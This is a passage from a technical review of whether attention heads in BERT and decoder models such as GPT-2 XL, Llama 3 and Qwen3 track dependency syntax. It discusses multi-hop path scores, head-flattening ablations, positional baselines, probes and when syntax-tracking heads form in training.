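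The score of the best single head stayed low for the smallest training sets, then rose sharply over a narrow range of sizes and levelled off. Models trained on too little text began to memorise it before any high-scoring head appeared. The best-head scores for the four most common relations (case, compound, det and nsubj) rose at about the same training-set size, which Catteau and colleagues took as a sign that the model acquires them together.

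They did not compare these scores with a positional baseline, so some of the joint rise could come from heads learning to attend to neighbouring words. This is a particular concern for compounds, where the full BERT-base improves little on guessing the next word. Scoring the non-adjacent edges separately would show whether the four relations emerge together.

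## What do the heads of decoder-only models track, and what happens when they are flattened?

In "He sat on the chair", Universal Dependencies (UD) links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on", but not "sat" to "on". Yet the best heads in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B match links like sat–on about twice as often as links like sat–chair. Flattening the heads that match links like sat–on makes GPT-2 XL somewhat worse at grammar and much worse at predicting the last word of a passage. Word distance probably explains a good part of why these links are matched more often, and some of the damage may come from flattening heads that just attend to the previous word.

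The evidence on decoders is limited. Only 28% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed looked solely at causal models, and most of the evidence below comes from one paper.

### GPT-2 small

Vig and Belinkov carried out the first such analysis of a decoder-only model. They automatically parsed 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and measured what share of each head's attention in GPT-2 small connects words linked by a dependency edge. The share was highest in layers 2 to 4 of the model's 12, counting from 0.

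Head 11 in layer 4 had the highest share, at 42%. It attends to the previous token almost regardless of content, and 42% of adjacent tokens in the corpus are joined by an edge, so a head that always attended to the previous token would score the same without any information about grammar. Heads whose attention reached further on average tended to have lower shares (a correlation of −.73). This is unsurprising, since the chance that an edge joins two tokens falls from 42% for neighbours to 7% at a distance of five and 2% at ten.

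Some heads seemed to respond to grammatical relations that span more than one edge of the parse tree. Head 10 in layer 11 attends from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun. In "prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany", it links "Germany" back to "prospects", three edges away. Vig and Belinkov thought this probably helps the model predict the verb that follows. A score that accepts only single edges would count the link as a miss.

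### Paths of two or three edges

To count links of this sort, Sashida and colleagues collected sequences of two or more edges, which they call multi-hop paths, from the training portion of the English Web Treebank. They paired every relation with every other and counted how often each pair forms a chain from a word to its dependent and on to that dependent's own dependent. They kept the chains that occurred at least 50 times, tried adding another edge to each, and repeated this until none of the longer chains reached the threshold. One of the three-edge paths is obj+nmod+case, which in "placed a book of science on the shelf" runs from "placed" through "book" and "science" to "of".

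The scoring ignores the words in the middle of a path. In "sat on the chair", a decoder head matches the edge obl if the strongest link from "chair" goes to "sat". It matches the path obl+case if the strongest link from "on" goes to "sat", even though the path runs through "chair".

For closer study, Sashida and colleagues picked nine relations that usually occur as part of a particular path, meaning that the path occurs more than half as often as the edge. The obl relation easily meets this threshold, with 9,095 paths for 9,150 edges, while acl barely meets it, with 816 for 1,493.

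| Edge | Path | Example | Edge joins | Path joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obl | obl+case | He sat on the chair | sat, chair | sat, on |
| conj | conj+cc | a small one and easily missed | one, missed | one, and |
| nmod | nmod+case | a book of science | book, science | book, of |
| advcl | advcl+mark | If someone committed a crime ..., prosecute the person | prosecute, committed | prosecute, If |
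| xcomp | xcomp+mark | going to get better | going, get | going, to |
| ccomp | ccomp+nsubj | You wonder if he was manipulating the market | wonder, manipulating | wonder, he |
| acl:relcl | acl:relcl+nsubj | a post I can relate to | post, relate | post, I |
| parataxis | parataxis+nsubj | Just go here, it's simply amazing | go, amazing | go, it |
| acl | acl+mark | talk that the night curfew might be implemented | talk, implemented | talk, that |

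The five paths that end in case or mark would be single edges under SUD. A high score for obl+case could therefore mean that a head skips over a word in the tree, or that it follows a tree that other linguists would draw.

### How often the heads match

The table gives the best head's score for each edge, followed by the best head's score for the path. These may be different heads.

| Edge / path | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | BERT-large |
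|---|---|---|---|---|
| obl / obl+case | 40.5 / 71.1 | 31.1 / 69.5 | 26.6 / 62.6 | 31.3 / 68.8 |
| conj / conj+cc | 39.1 / 45.6 | 47.9 / 51.9 | 45.6 / 48.5 | 49.0 / 59.4 |
| nmod / nmod+case | 42.3 / 76.4 | 45.1 / 82.9 | 31.8 / 78.8 | 37.8 / 85.8 |
| advcl / advcl+mark | 20.6 / 41.1 | 20.6 / 48.0 | 18.2 / 38.2 | 35.8 / 45.4 |
| xcomp / xcomp+mark | 67.5 / 94.7 | 52.3 / 92.1 | 54.6 / 94.1 | 83.4 / 96.6 |
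| ccomp / ccomp+nsubj | 49.5 / 55.0 | 43.8 / 64.7 | 52.3 / 52.5 | 56.6 / 49.7 |
| acl:relcl / acl:relcl+nsubj | 46.3 / 61.0 | 58.7 / 68.6 | 49.8 / 63.5 | 39.6 / 61.9 |
| parataxis / parataxis+nsubj | 17.4 / 25.2 | 19.7 / 20.6 | 16.8 / 22.9 | 23.2 / 15.9 |
| acl / acl+mark | 42.5 / 82.0 | 54.3 / 88.1 | 46.6 / 85.7 | 49.8 / 83.1 |

The path scores higher than the edge in all 27 decoder comparisons, by margins ranging from a few tenths of a point to more than 40 points. But the path also scores higher in seven of the nine BERT-large comparisons, so the pattern doesn't depend on a causal mask.

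BERT differs from the decoders when the path is compared with its other edge, the one that attaches the function word or the subject. Their scores are:

| Edge | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| case | 46.3 | 73.7 | 48.6 | 89.3 |
| cc | 42.4 | 50.4 | 36.0 | 63.9 |
| mark | 46.1 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 69.7 |
| nsubj | 36.5 | 37.1 | 37.0 | 67.1 |

A path outscores both of its edges in 20 of the 27 decoder comparisons but in only 2 of the 9 for BERT-large. Sashida and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word under a causal mask favours short links through a nearby function word, and that these links are less useful to BERT because it can attend in both directions.

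That may be right, but the scoring would produce some of the difference anyway. In a decoder, "chair" has edges to "sat", "on" and "the", but its strongest link can go to only one of them. The parent of "on" hasn't appeared yet, so "on" has no edge to any earlier word, and the verb is its nearest relative among the words it can attend to. A decoder that collects grammatical information at "on" has to link it to something further up the tree.

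In "chased the cat from ...", a decoder has to process "from" before it knows whether the preposition belongs to the verb ("from the room") or to the noun ("from the shelter"). Some misses on obl+case must therefore reflect missing information rather than a failure to track syntax.

The published scores don't cover det or obj, the relations on which BERT's heads beat their baselines by the widest margins. The best evidence that a Llama head tracks a single edge is the 73.7% score on case.

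### Is it only distance?

Paths in the study are usually shorter than their edges. For example, "sat" is next to "on" but three words from "chair". Sashida and colleagues plotted the average distances for the nine pairs and suggest that the shorter distance may be one reason the paths score higher.

Probe results make this plausible. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five models, including the decoder-only GPT-2 and GPT-J, and scored each relation separately. In all five, accuracy dropped steeply over the first few words of distance and then almost levelled off. Shortening a link from three words to one therefore falls in the range where distance affects accuracy most.

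To test whether heads that attend to the previous word caused the pattern, Sashida and colleagues removed all pairs of adjacent words and scored the rest. They report this for three of the nine pairs, and the results are more mixed than their conclusion that the main patterns persist. Each cell in the table again gives the edge's score followed by the path's.

| Edge / path | Paths removed | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
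|---|---|---|---|---|
| obl / obl+case | 48% | 40.7 / 56.6 | 31.4 / 48.8 | 26.2 / 56.3 |
| conj / conj+cc | 42% | 39.1 / 37.4 | 47.8 / 36.1 | 45.6 / 31.9 |
| nmod / nmod+case | 85% | 42.6 / 37.3 | 45.1 / 41.5 | 32.0 / 44.0 |

The path obl+case stays well above obl in all three decoders. But conj+cc drops below conj in all three, and nmod+case drops below nmod in GPT-2 XL and Llama. Four of the nine comparisons that favoured the path before still do.

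Sashida and colleagues report no fixed-distance baseline, but their counts let us calculate one for these paths. A decoder head that always attended to the previous word would match exactly the adjacent pairs, so its score would equal the share of pairs that the test removed. On nmod+case it would score 85%, higher than the best head in any of the three decoders. The seemingly high scores of 76% to 83% are what a slightly unreliable previous-word head would produce. On conj+cc, the best heads beat this baseline by only 4 to 10 points.

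The same probably applies to xcomp+mark and acl+mark, the other paths with scores above 80%. "To" usually comes right after "going" or "want", and "that" right after "talk". Unless we know how many pairs are adjacent, we can't tell how much of the 94.7% would be left.

For obl+case, the heads clearly beat the previous-word guess, by 15 to 23 points. Even if the best GPT-2 XL head had found every adjacent pair, it would still have needed to find at least 44% of the non-adjacent pairs to reach 71.1%. It is unclear whether such heads follow the attachment of the preposition or link each preposition to the nearest verb on its left, which would require only telling verbs from other words. Sentences like "chased the cat that slept on the chair" and "chased the cat that slept from the room" would distinguish the two, because the nearest verb, "slept", is correct in the first but not in the second,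 where "from" attaches to "chased".

The scores for single edges also need a baseline. A previous-word head would score only about 2% on obl, but Htut and colleagues calculated a positional baseline of 24.0% on PUD. If the figure is similar for the English Web Treebank, the best head in Qwen3-8B, at 26.6%, hardly tracks obl, while the best head in GPT-2 XL beats the baseline by about 16 points.

Llama's score on case holds up better when adjacent pairs are excluded. Its best head still matches 68.0% of the remaining edges, compared with 31.3% in GPT-2 XL and 46.5% in Qwen3-8B. Many of these edges are probably two words long, as in "on the chair", so a head that always attended two words back would also do fairly well.

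### Flattening the heads

To find out whether the models use these links, Sashida and colleagues ranked all heads in each decoder by their score on obl and again by their score on obl+case, and took the top 10% of each list. Each set has 120 heads in GPT-2 XL, 102 in Llama 3 8B and 115 in Qwen3-8B. They then flattened either set, or both combined, and tested the model again.

Flattening replaces a head's weights with an even spread, except for the weight on the first token, which Sashida and colleagues left alone to avoid disturbing attention sinks. Counting tokens from 0, the new weights for token i are

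$$A'_{i0} = A_{i0}, \qquad A'_{ij} = \frac{1 - A_{i0}}{i} \quad \text{for } 1 \le j \le i$$

Suppose a head's attention row for "chased" has weights of .60 for a marker at the start and .04, .02, .30 and .04 for "The", "old", "dog" and "chased". After flattening, the marker keeps its .60 and each of the four words gets .10. The head still passes along information from the words so far, but it now averages them equally instead of drawing mostly on "dog".

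The two tests were BLiMP and LAMBADA. BLiMP consists of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which can't be guessed from the final sentence alone.

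For GPT-2 XL, accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points, according to Sashida and colleagues:

| Flattened heads | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for obl | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top 10% for obl+case | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets combined | 7.11 | 32.99 |

As a control, flattening randomly chosen heads, as many as in the combined set, did less damage than flattening any of the three targeted sets. When the share of flattened heads varied from 5% to 25%, flattening the heads chosen by path usually still did more damage.

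Llama 3 8B was an exception on LAMBADA, where the gap between the effects of flattening the targeted heads and flattening random ones was smaller. The path heads' greater effect was also less clear when Sashida and colleagues split BLiMP into its individual tests, since flattening them tended to lower accuracy only slightly more than flattening the edge heads, and the difference was not always pronounced.

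The other eight pairs gave similar results except for parataxis, where flattening either set did about as much damage as flattening random heads. Sashida and colleagues note that parataxis covers a mix of loosely connected clauses, which might prevent any head from specialising in it. Vigneaux and colleagues' probes also did badly on parataxis, even though it was about as common in their data as a relation that the probes recovered very well. The probes did even worse on advcl, but flattening the advcl heads followed the usual pattern, so flattening the heads for a hard-to-recover relation can still do more damage than flattening random heads.

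Parataxis offers some reassurance that ranking heads by a relation doesn't automatically select heads that are damaging to flatten. It isn't a strong control, though, because the best head scores only about 20% on parataxis, so the top 10% of heads may be close to a random selection.

### What else could explain the losses

Sashida and colleagues conclude that models rely on both edges and paths. The larger loss from flattening the combined set is weak support for this, because that set contains more heads. If the two rankings were unrelated, the edge and path sets in GPT-2 XL would share about 12 heads, and the combined set would contain 228, compared with 120 in each separate set. The rankings are correlated (.64 in GPT-2 XL, .56 in Qwen3-8B and .37 in Llama), so the combined set is smaller than 228, but it must still have more than 120 heads. A fairer comparison would add the next-ranked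 heads to the path set until it was as large as the combined set.

The two sets of heads may be partly redundant. On BLiMP, the losses from flattening each set separately add up to 6.16 points, while flattening both together loses 7.11, even though heads in both sets are then counted only once. On LAMBADA, the corresponding figures are 29.87 and 32.99. Each set could be partly making up for the loss of the other, or damage could grow faster than the number of flattened heads, whatever they track.

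The two sets also share some heads, so comparing the sets doesn't isolate the heads that specialise in paths. Isolating them would require flattening only the heads that are in one set but not the other.

#### Layers and sinks

The random controls match the targeted sets in number but not in layer. In GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-8B, the top heads for obl and obl+case cluster in shallow layers, where damage can affect every later layer. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) tested the effect of matching layers by disabling groups of heads and measuring how well models copied a repeated sequence of random tokens. In Pythia-160m, disabling 25 random heads reduced copying by 6.9%, but by 27.4% when the heads came from the same layers as the targeted group. In GPT-2 small, matching the layers made almost no difference (2.4% and 2.9%), so it is unclear whether the mismatch is a serious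 problem for the models that Sashida and colleagues tested.

They report the clustering for GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-8B but not for Llama, where the targeted heads lost some of their advantage, so the clustering may explain part of that advantage. But layers can't easily explain why flattening path heads does more damage than flattening edge heads, because the two sets showed no consistent difference in depth.

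Attention sinks may be a bigger problem for the controls. Flattening leaves the first token's weight alone, so in a head that gives that token .96, as in the example above, it would only redistribute the other .04. A random selection will contain many heads with strong sinks. The targeted heads have high scores because their strongest links often go to other tokens, so flattening them moves more attention. This would probably do more damage than flattening random heads, even if none of the targeted heads' links were grammatical. The same may be true of path heads compared with edge heads, since the strongest links of path heads match a real word more often. Random heads with similar sink weights would make a better control.

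#### Heads that attend to the previous word

Ranking heads by obl+case also favours heads that attend to the previous word. A head that always attends to the previous word would score 48% on obl+case, which is probably enough for the top 10%, but it would score 2% on obl and rank near the bottom. The path set is therefore likely to contain previous-word heads that the edge set lacks.

Previous-word heads matter for reasons that have little to do with parse trees. Induction heads rely on them to copy from earlier text. If a story has mentioned "Ms Alvarez" and the model reaches "Ms" again, an induction head attends to "Alvarez", which makes that name a likely next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains why one head can't do this alone. An attention score depends only on the vectors of the two tokens involved, and the vector for "Alvarez" doesn't include the fact that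 "Ms" came before it until an earlier previous-word head adds that information.

In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 is one of the heads with this function. It also had the best match with dependency edges in Vig and Belinkov's study. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes how it passes information to an induction head in layer 5. Wang compared the weights of all pairs of heads to find which are set up to pass information to each other, and this head ranked first for all five induction heads.

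Copying helps on LAMBADA, because the missing word has often occurred earlier in the passage. This could explain much of why the loss was 25.17 points for the path heads but only 4.70 for the edge heads. Losing a single previous-word head wouldn't explain the gap, since disabling head 11 in layer 4 reduced GPT-2 small's copying ability by only 1.9%. But Wang found that other heads can take over, and disabling a group of 30 that included them removed 94.7% of that ability. Flattening 120 heads at once might disable the replacements too.

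Flattening path heads did more damage than flattening edge heads on both tests, about 3.6 times as much on BLiMP and 5.4 times as much on LAMBADA. If path heads mainly supplied syntax, one might expect this gap to be larger on BLiMP, the grammar test. The raw drops in accuracy are harder to compare across the tests, because guessing gets 50% on BLiMP and almost nothing on LAMBADA, and because damage that lowers the probability of both sentences in a BLiMP pair equally doesn't change the score.

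#### Function words

Path heads could also matter because of the words they start from. Six of the nine paths end in a preposition, a conjunction or a word like "that" or "to", and Yang and colleagues have shown that small GPT-2 models depend on such function words. In models trained on ordinary English, a few heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, accounted for most of the attention to function words. Blocking attention to and from these words lowered accuracy on BLiMP, by an amount that varied between training runs, and deleting the words lowered it further. The path heads could therefore be important for grammar without representing a path through a tree.

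Flattening a tenth of a model's heads at once can't distinguish between these explanations. Testing one head at a time can be more specific. For example, *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) traced a strong influence on Llama 3 8B's choice of sentence structure to a single head in layer 14. For multi-hop paths, a useful next step would be to rank heads by their scores on non-adjacent pairs only, which would exclude the previous-word heads, and then flatten the top-ranked heads. If BLiMP accuracy still fell by several points while copying stayed intact, that would be much stronger evidence that GPT-2 XL uses links like sat–on for grammar.

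## How much of the tree is spread over many heads?

The best single head in BERT-base finds the right parent for about a third of English words. Combining several heads raises this to between 52% and 77%, depending on the method and how much it learns from annotated trees. The highest scores are the hardest to interpret, because the method may have learned some of the grammar from those trees rather than from BERT.

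### One probe for all the heads

Clark and colleagues trained a probe that works like a simple parser. For each word j, it gives every other word i a probability of being j's parent:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} \left(w_k A^{k}_{ij} + u_k A^{k}_{ji}\right)\right)$$

Here Aᵏ holds the attention weights of head k. The probe has two coefficients per head: w scales attention from the candidate parent to the word, and u scales attention from the word to the candidate. Training on annotated sentences sets these 288 coefficients and leaves BERT unchanged. A head that usually attends from a word to its parent should get a large u, while a head unrelated to the tree should get coefficients near zero.

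This probe reached a UAS of 61%. Its main weakness is that a head's coefficients are the same for every word. Suppose "The" puts .70 of its attention on "dog" and .20 on "old" in a determiner head, but .10 on "dog" and .80 on "old" in an object head, where attention from determiners is arbitrary. If the two heads have equal coefficients, the probe picks "old" as the parent of "The", because the weights for "old" sum to 1.00 and those for "dog" to .80. A lower coefficient for the object head would correct this but might make the probe pick the wrong parent for "cats".

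A second probe therefore lets the coefficients depend on the words:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} \left(W_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\, A^{k}_{ij} + U_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\, A^{k}_{ji}\right)\right)$$

The vector v for each word comes from GloVe, an older method that builds a word's vector from the words it tends to occur with and uses the same vector in every sentence. ⊕ means joining two vectors end to end. For "the" and "dog", the probe can now learn to rely on the determiner head and ignore the object head. This version scored 77%.

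| What the method reads | UAS |
|---|---|
| Nothing (right-branching chain) | 26 |
| Attention from BERT with random weights, and word vectors | 30 |
| Best single head | 34.5 |
| Word vectors and distance, without BERT | 58 |
| BERT's attention | 61 |
| BERT's attention and word vectors | 77 |

The word vectors make the 77% hard to interpret. A small network that saw only the two words' vectors and the distance between them scored 58%, so much of the tree is predictable without BERT. The random-weights control, which used the same probe and word vectors, scored only 30%, but it is a weaker control than it looks because the word vectors can only scale the attention weights. If a head spread its attention evenly, its term in the formula would reduce to one score for the candidate plus another for the dependent. The dependent's score is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out. The probe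 could then learn which words are often parents, but not which words go together or how far apart they usually are.

Several of BERT's trained heads attend to the next or the previous word, which gives the probe distance information that the control probably lacks. The network that had both words and distance is therefore the fairer comparison, and the lead over it is 19 points instead of 47, which is still large. The 61% is a better estimate of what the attention weights contain by themselves, because a probe with 288 coefficients and no access to the words can learn little English grammar itself.

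### Averaging a few heads per relation

Limisiewicz and colleagues used annotated trees only to choose heads. Their method builds a labelled tree in five steps:

1. For each relation and each direction of attention, rank BERT's 144 heads by recall.
2. Start with the best head and go down the list, adding a head whenever averaging its attention weights with those already chosen raises recall. Once there are four heads, a new one can only replace an old one.
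3. Flip one of the relation's two averaged matrices so that both have the same orientation, then combine them with a geometric mean that gives more weight to the direction with higher recall.
4. For every pair of words, keep the largest value across the 12 relations and record which relation it came from.
5. Run the spanning-tree algorithm with the annotated root, and label each edge with the recorded relation.

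The 12 relations exclude those between clauses. The results for English, with variations on the method, were:

| Method | Heads used | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching chain, root supplied | 0 | 35.5 | |
| Best single head | 1 | 37.2 | |
| One head per relation and direction | 15 | 37.4 | 9.5 |
| Up to four heads per direction, shared by all relations | 8 | 51.2 | |
| Up to four heads per relation and direction | 48 | 52.0 | 21.7 |
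| The same, with heads chosen on 20 sentences | 36 | 43.6 | 14.5 |

Using a separate specialist head for each relation barely improves on the best single head, which is surprising given how well some specialists do on their own relation. Step 4 is probably the cause, since taking the maximum keeps the false links that a specialist makes for words outside its relation. Averaging four heads weakens these links, because a false link is less likely to be strong in all four.

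Limisiewicz and colleagues conclude that syntactic information is spread across many heads. However, eight heads score within a point of the 48, and the extra heads are needed mainly for the labels.

The gain in recall from averaging heads suggests how far a relation is split between them. With the modified UD trees, recall rose from 62.7% to 76.0% for subjects and from 41.5% to 54.7% for nouns that modify other nouns, both in the parent-to-dependent direction. Recall for determiners was 95.2% with one head and rose only two points. For most relations, adding a second head produced nearly all of the improvement. Heads sometimes divide a relation by distance, with one linking nearby objects to their verbs and another linking more distant ones, much like the two adjective heads.

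A single attention head can also track several relations. Choosing one head for each of 12 relations in two directions gave 24 choices but only 15 different heads. In multilingual BERT, adjectives, determiners and auxiliaries share attention heads in all of the nine languages tested except Japanese. These shared heads tend to link a word to the main word of its phrase, whatever that word's part of speech. Heads that track subjects seldom track another relation.

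The use of one head for several relations probably explains much of the low LAS. If one head links both "The" and "old" to "dog", we can't tell from its weights which link is det and which is amod.

The method works less well in some languages. With multilingual BERT, the trees scored 6 to 16 points above the chain in English, French, Czech and Finnish, but below it in Turkish (29.3% against 38.8%) and Korean (28.8% against 49.3%). Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that languages with the verb at the end may be poorly represented in the model's training text. That can't be the whole explanation for Korean, because Ravishankar and colleagues found a single head in multilingual BERT that scored nine points above the chain in that language. They ignored the direction of dependencies when scoring, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but part of the problem may come from how the heads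 were chosen and combined.

### Reading labels with Bayes' rule

Both of these methods favour pairs with large attention weights. A small or moderate weight can also be informative if it is typical of one relation and rare elsewhere. In *An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use this to extract labelled trees without training a network, treating each head's attention score for a pair of words as a measurement.

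Their code, *IPBP*, published by ChristLBUPT, first collects the scores of every head on annotated sentences. It then estimates how the scores are distributed for each relation, using kernel density estimation. In its standard form, this replaces each observed score with a small bump and averages the bumps into a smooth curve:

$$\hat{f}(a \mid l) = \frac{1}{n_l\, b}\sum_{m=1}^{n_l} K\!\left(\frac{a - a_m}{b}\right)$$

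Here n is the number of pairs with label l, the values a with subscript m are their scores, K is the shape of the bump and b its width. From these curves one can calculate the mutual information between a head's score A and the label L:

$$I(A; L) = \sum_{l} p(l) \int \hat{f}(a \mid l)\, \log \frac{\hat{f}(a \mid l)}{\hat{f}(a)}\, da$$

The mutual information between a head's scores and the labels of pairs is zero if the scores have the same distribution for every label, and it grows the more a pair's score reduces uncertainty about its label. A head can have high mutual information even if its strongest links never go to a parent.

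Bayes' rule then turns a score into a probability for each label:

$$p(l \mid a) = \frac{p(l)\, \hat{f}(a \mid l)}{\hat{f}(a)}$$

Suppose, in an invented example, that 2% of word pairs are a verb and its object and 98% are unlinked. In one head, a certain score is 30 times as common among verb-object pairs as among unlinked pairs. A pair with that score has odds of 60 to 98 of being a verb and its object, or a probability of 38%. In a second head, the pair's score is ten times as common among verb-object pairs, which alone would give a probability of 17%. If the two heads' scores are independent within each group, together they give odds of 600 to 98, or a probability of 86%.

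Real heads aren't independent. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer of BERT often have similar attention patterns, so multiplying their evidence in this way would count some of it twice.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on several open-source language models and report that it compares well with a large set of baselines. In the code, some baselines, such as LFF and V-Network, train a neural network and others, such as Probeless and IoU, do not, but each produces a matrix that replaces the mutual information. The same procedure then extracts the trees, so the comparison is largely between ways of judging which heads are informative.

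The "parameter-free" method still needs annotated trees, which supply both the curves and p(l), the frequency of each label. But a method that works from attention scores alone can't learn facts about particular words, as Clark and colleagues' second probe could.

### Probes on hidden states

Other researchers skip the attention weights and look for the tree in the hidden states, the token vectors that pass from layer to layer. The usual tool is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. It learns a single matrix, B, and uses it to measure a distance between two words:

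$$d(i,j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

The vectors h are the hidden states of the two words at one layer. Training adjusts B to bring this squared distance as close as possible to the number of edges between the words in the parse tree. In "The old dog chased cats", the neighbours "The" and "old" should be two apart, because both depend on "dog", while "The" and "cats" should be three apart. The predicted tree connects all the words with the smallest total distance, and its edges have no directions or labels. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies this method to every layer of the models it studies, with a B that reduces each hidden state to 64 numbers.

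On BERT, the structural probe had a UUAS of 80%. Clark and colleagues took the similarity to their own probe's 77% as a sign that BERT's hidden states contain little syntactic information beyond what is in its attention. The comparison is rough, as they say. UUAS ignores the direction of dependencies, which makes the 80% easier to reach, but the structural probe also uses just one layer, while theirs uses the heads of all twelve. Their probe also relies on word vectors from outside BERT. This is arguably fair, since hidden states contain information about the words too, but with attention alone the gap would be 19 points.

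The structural probe's largest weakness is that its accuracy drops steeply with the distance between words. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that this distance affects accuracy more than depth in the tree does. In nested sentences like "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes did better on the innermost subject because it is closest to its verb, even though it is deepest in the tree. On ordinary text, they did no better on edges at depth ten than a tree built from the raw hidden states without any training.

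An extended version of the probe, which also predicts direction and labels, often failed when a single noun came between the subject and the verb. In sentences of the form "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link the verb to the nearer noun as well as to the subject, and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. Errors were more frequent when the two nouns matched in number. The problem was less severe with BERT-large, which can attend in both directions.

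Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the low scores. Most of the edges that the probe learns from join adjacent words, which may bias it towards short links. The models may encode syntax in a way that a linear map distorts, or they may not fully represent it. The low scores would reflect a limitation of the models rather than the probe only in the last case.

Accuracy also varies widely by relation. Vigneaux and colleagues found the highest scores for fixed multiword expressions, passive auxiliaries and the "there" of "there is", and higher scores for objects than for subjects. BERT's attention heads show a similar pattern. They beat the baseline by a wide margin on objects and passive auxiliaries but do poorly on adverbial clauses.

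Three properties of a relation accounted for 74% of the variation in the probe's accuracy across 42 relations in BERT-base: the average distance between the two words, how much that distance varies, and how diverse the parents are. The diversity measure counts words with similar meanings as nearly the same word. At a given distance, relations with more diverse parents were harder to recover. Vigneaux and colleagues conjecture that an attention head cannot easily link dependents to parents whose vectors point in many different directions. If so, the same relations would be hard for heads and probes, as their similar profiles suggest.

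### Information that no head's links show

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, asked how much of the tree an attention head could compute if it had the right matrices. They froze multilingual BERT and trained a new head on its hidden states, with a query matrix and a key matrix of the usual size. To score the head on a whole tree, they multiplied its attention weights along the tree's edges and divided by the sum of the same product over every possible tree:

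$$q(\text{tree}) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in \text{tree}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{tree}'} \prod_{(i,j) \in \text{tree}'} w_{ij}}$$

They measured the result in bits, where each bit halves the number of equally likely trees. A much larger network, trained to parse as well as possible, extracted an estimated 31.2 bits about the tree of an English sentence. The new head, reading layer 7, extracted 28.0 bits. The 3.2-bit difference means that the head leaves about nine times as many possible trees as the larger network, out of what may have been billions. RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, gave 25.5 and 27.7 bits, and an untrained model gave far less.

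They then put the weights of BERT's own heads into the same formula, and no head produced anything close to a parse tree, consistent with Htut and colleagues' findings. A single head can compute much of a tree, as Ravishankar and colleagues also found when they fine-tuned heads, but BERT's own training didn't produce such a head.

Hidden states can contain information that doesn't appear in any head's strongest links. A BERT-base hidden state has 768 numbers, and a head's query and key matrices each reduce it to 64, so the information may lie in directions that no head uses to compute its attention weights. It may also be divided among heads, as Limisiewicz and colleagues found for subjects. Or a head in an earlier layer may have already copied information about "chased" into the vector for "dog". Later layers can then use it there without attending from "dog" to "chased" again, so a probe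 on their hidden states could recover an edge that their attention weights don't show.

The strongest-link rule also discards a parent's weight when it is only the second largest, but a method that uses all the weights can combine it with evidence from other heads.

### What the trained reader adds

The methods differ enormously in how much they learn from annotated trees:

| Method | Reads | Learned from annotated trees |
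|---|---|---|
| Averaged heads | Attention | A choice of at most 96 heads |
| Probe without word vectors | Attention | 288 coefficients |
| Structural probe on BERT-base | Hidden states of one layer | 49,152 numbers |
| Newly trained head | Hidden states of one layer | 98,304 numbers |

A method with more parameters can extract more of what the model has encoded, but it can also learn more grammar from the treebank. For example, a probe can easily tell from the hidden state for "the" that the word is a determiner. It can then learn from the treebank that determiners attach to a following noun, even if the model has never connected the two words.

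Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Many prefer simple probes, which have less capacity to learn the task themselves. *Information Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that if the aim is to estimate how much information the vectors contain, one should use the best probe available, however complex, because a weaker one gives an underestimate. But a good enough parser can work out the tree from the words alone, and by this measure BERT's hidden states contain no more information about the tree than the sentence itself does.

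Pimentel and colleagues therefore propose giving the probe the same capacity as the component under study, so their probe is an attention head. A probe can also be too restricted. When they used one matrix for both queries and keys, much as the structural probe does, the best result in English fell from 28 bits to 23. Their probe shares the architecture of BERT's heads but was trained differently. BERT's heads learned their matrices by predicting hidden words, while the probe learned its matrices from trees that linguists had annotated.

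## When do syntax-tracking heads form, and does grammar depend on them?

In BERT, syntax-tracking heads form abruptly, fairly early in training, and grammar scores start to climb soon afterwards. Much the same happens in GPT-2 and Pythia. When researchers penalise attention between grammatically linked words during training, the heads don't form and the model does worse at grammar. This is better evidence than timing alone that grammar depends on the heads. But the penalty also discourages other kinds of attention, including attention to neighbouring words, so some of the decline may have little to do with syntax.

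### The jump in BERT

Chen and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch three times, with different random seeds, and analysed the first 300,000 steps. Each step updated the model's weights once, using 256 sequences of 512 tokens. They tracked the loss on hidden words, accuracy on BLiMP, and the aggregate best-head score.

In every run, the head score jumped within a short window. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, starting at the same time as the jump. BLiMP accuracy began its own sharp rise a little later, when the head score had levelled off but the loss was still falling. To date each rise, Chen and colleagues looked for the point where a curve f bends upwards most sharply:

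$$\text{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t\ [f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]$$

Suppose a score is .20 at 15,000 steps, .22 at 20,000, .45 at 25,000 and .47 at 30,000. The break is at 20,000 steps, where the next gain (.23) exceeds the previous one (.02) by .21, the largest difference. Chen and colleagues call the break in the head score the structure onset and the break in BLiMP accuracy the capabilities onset.

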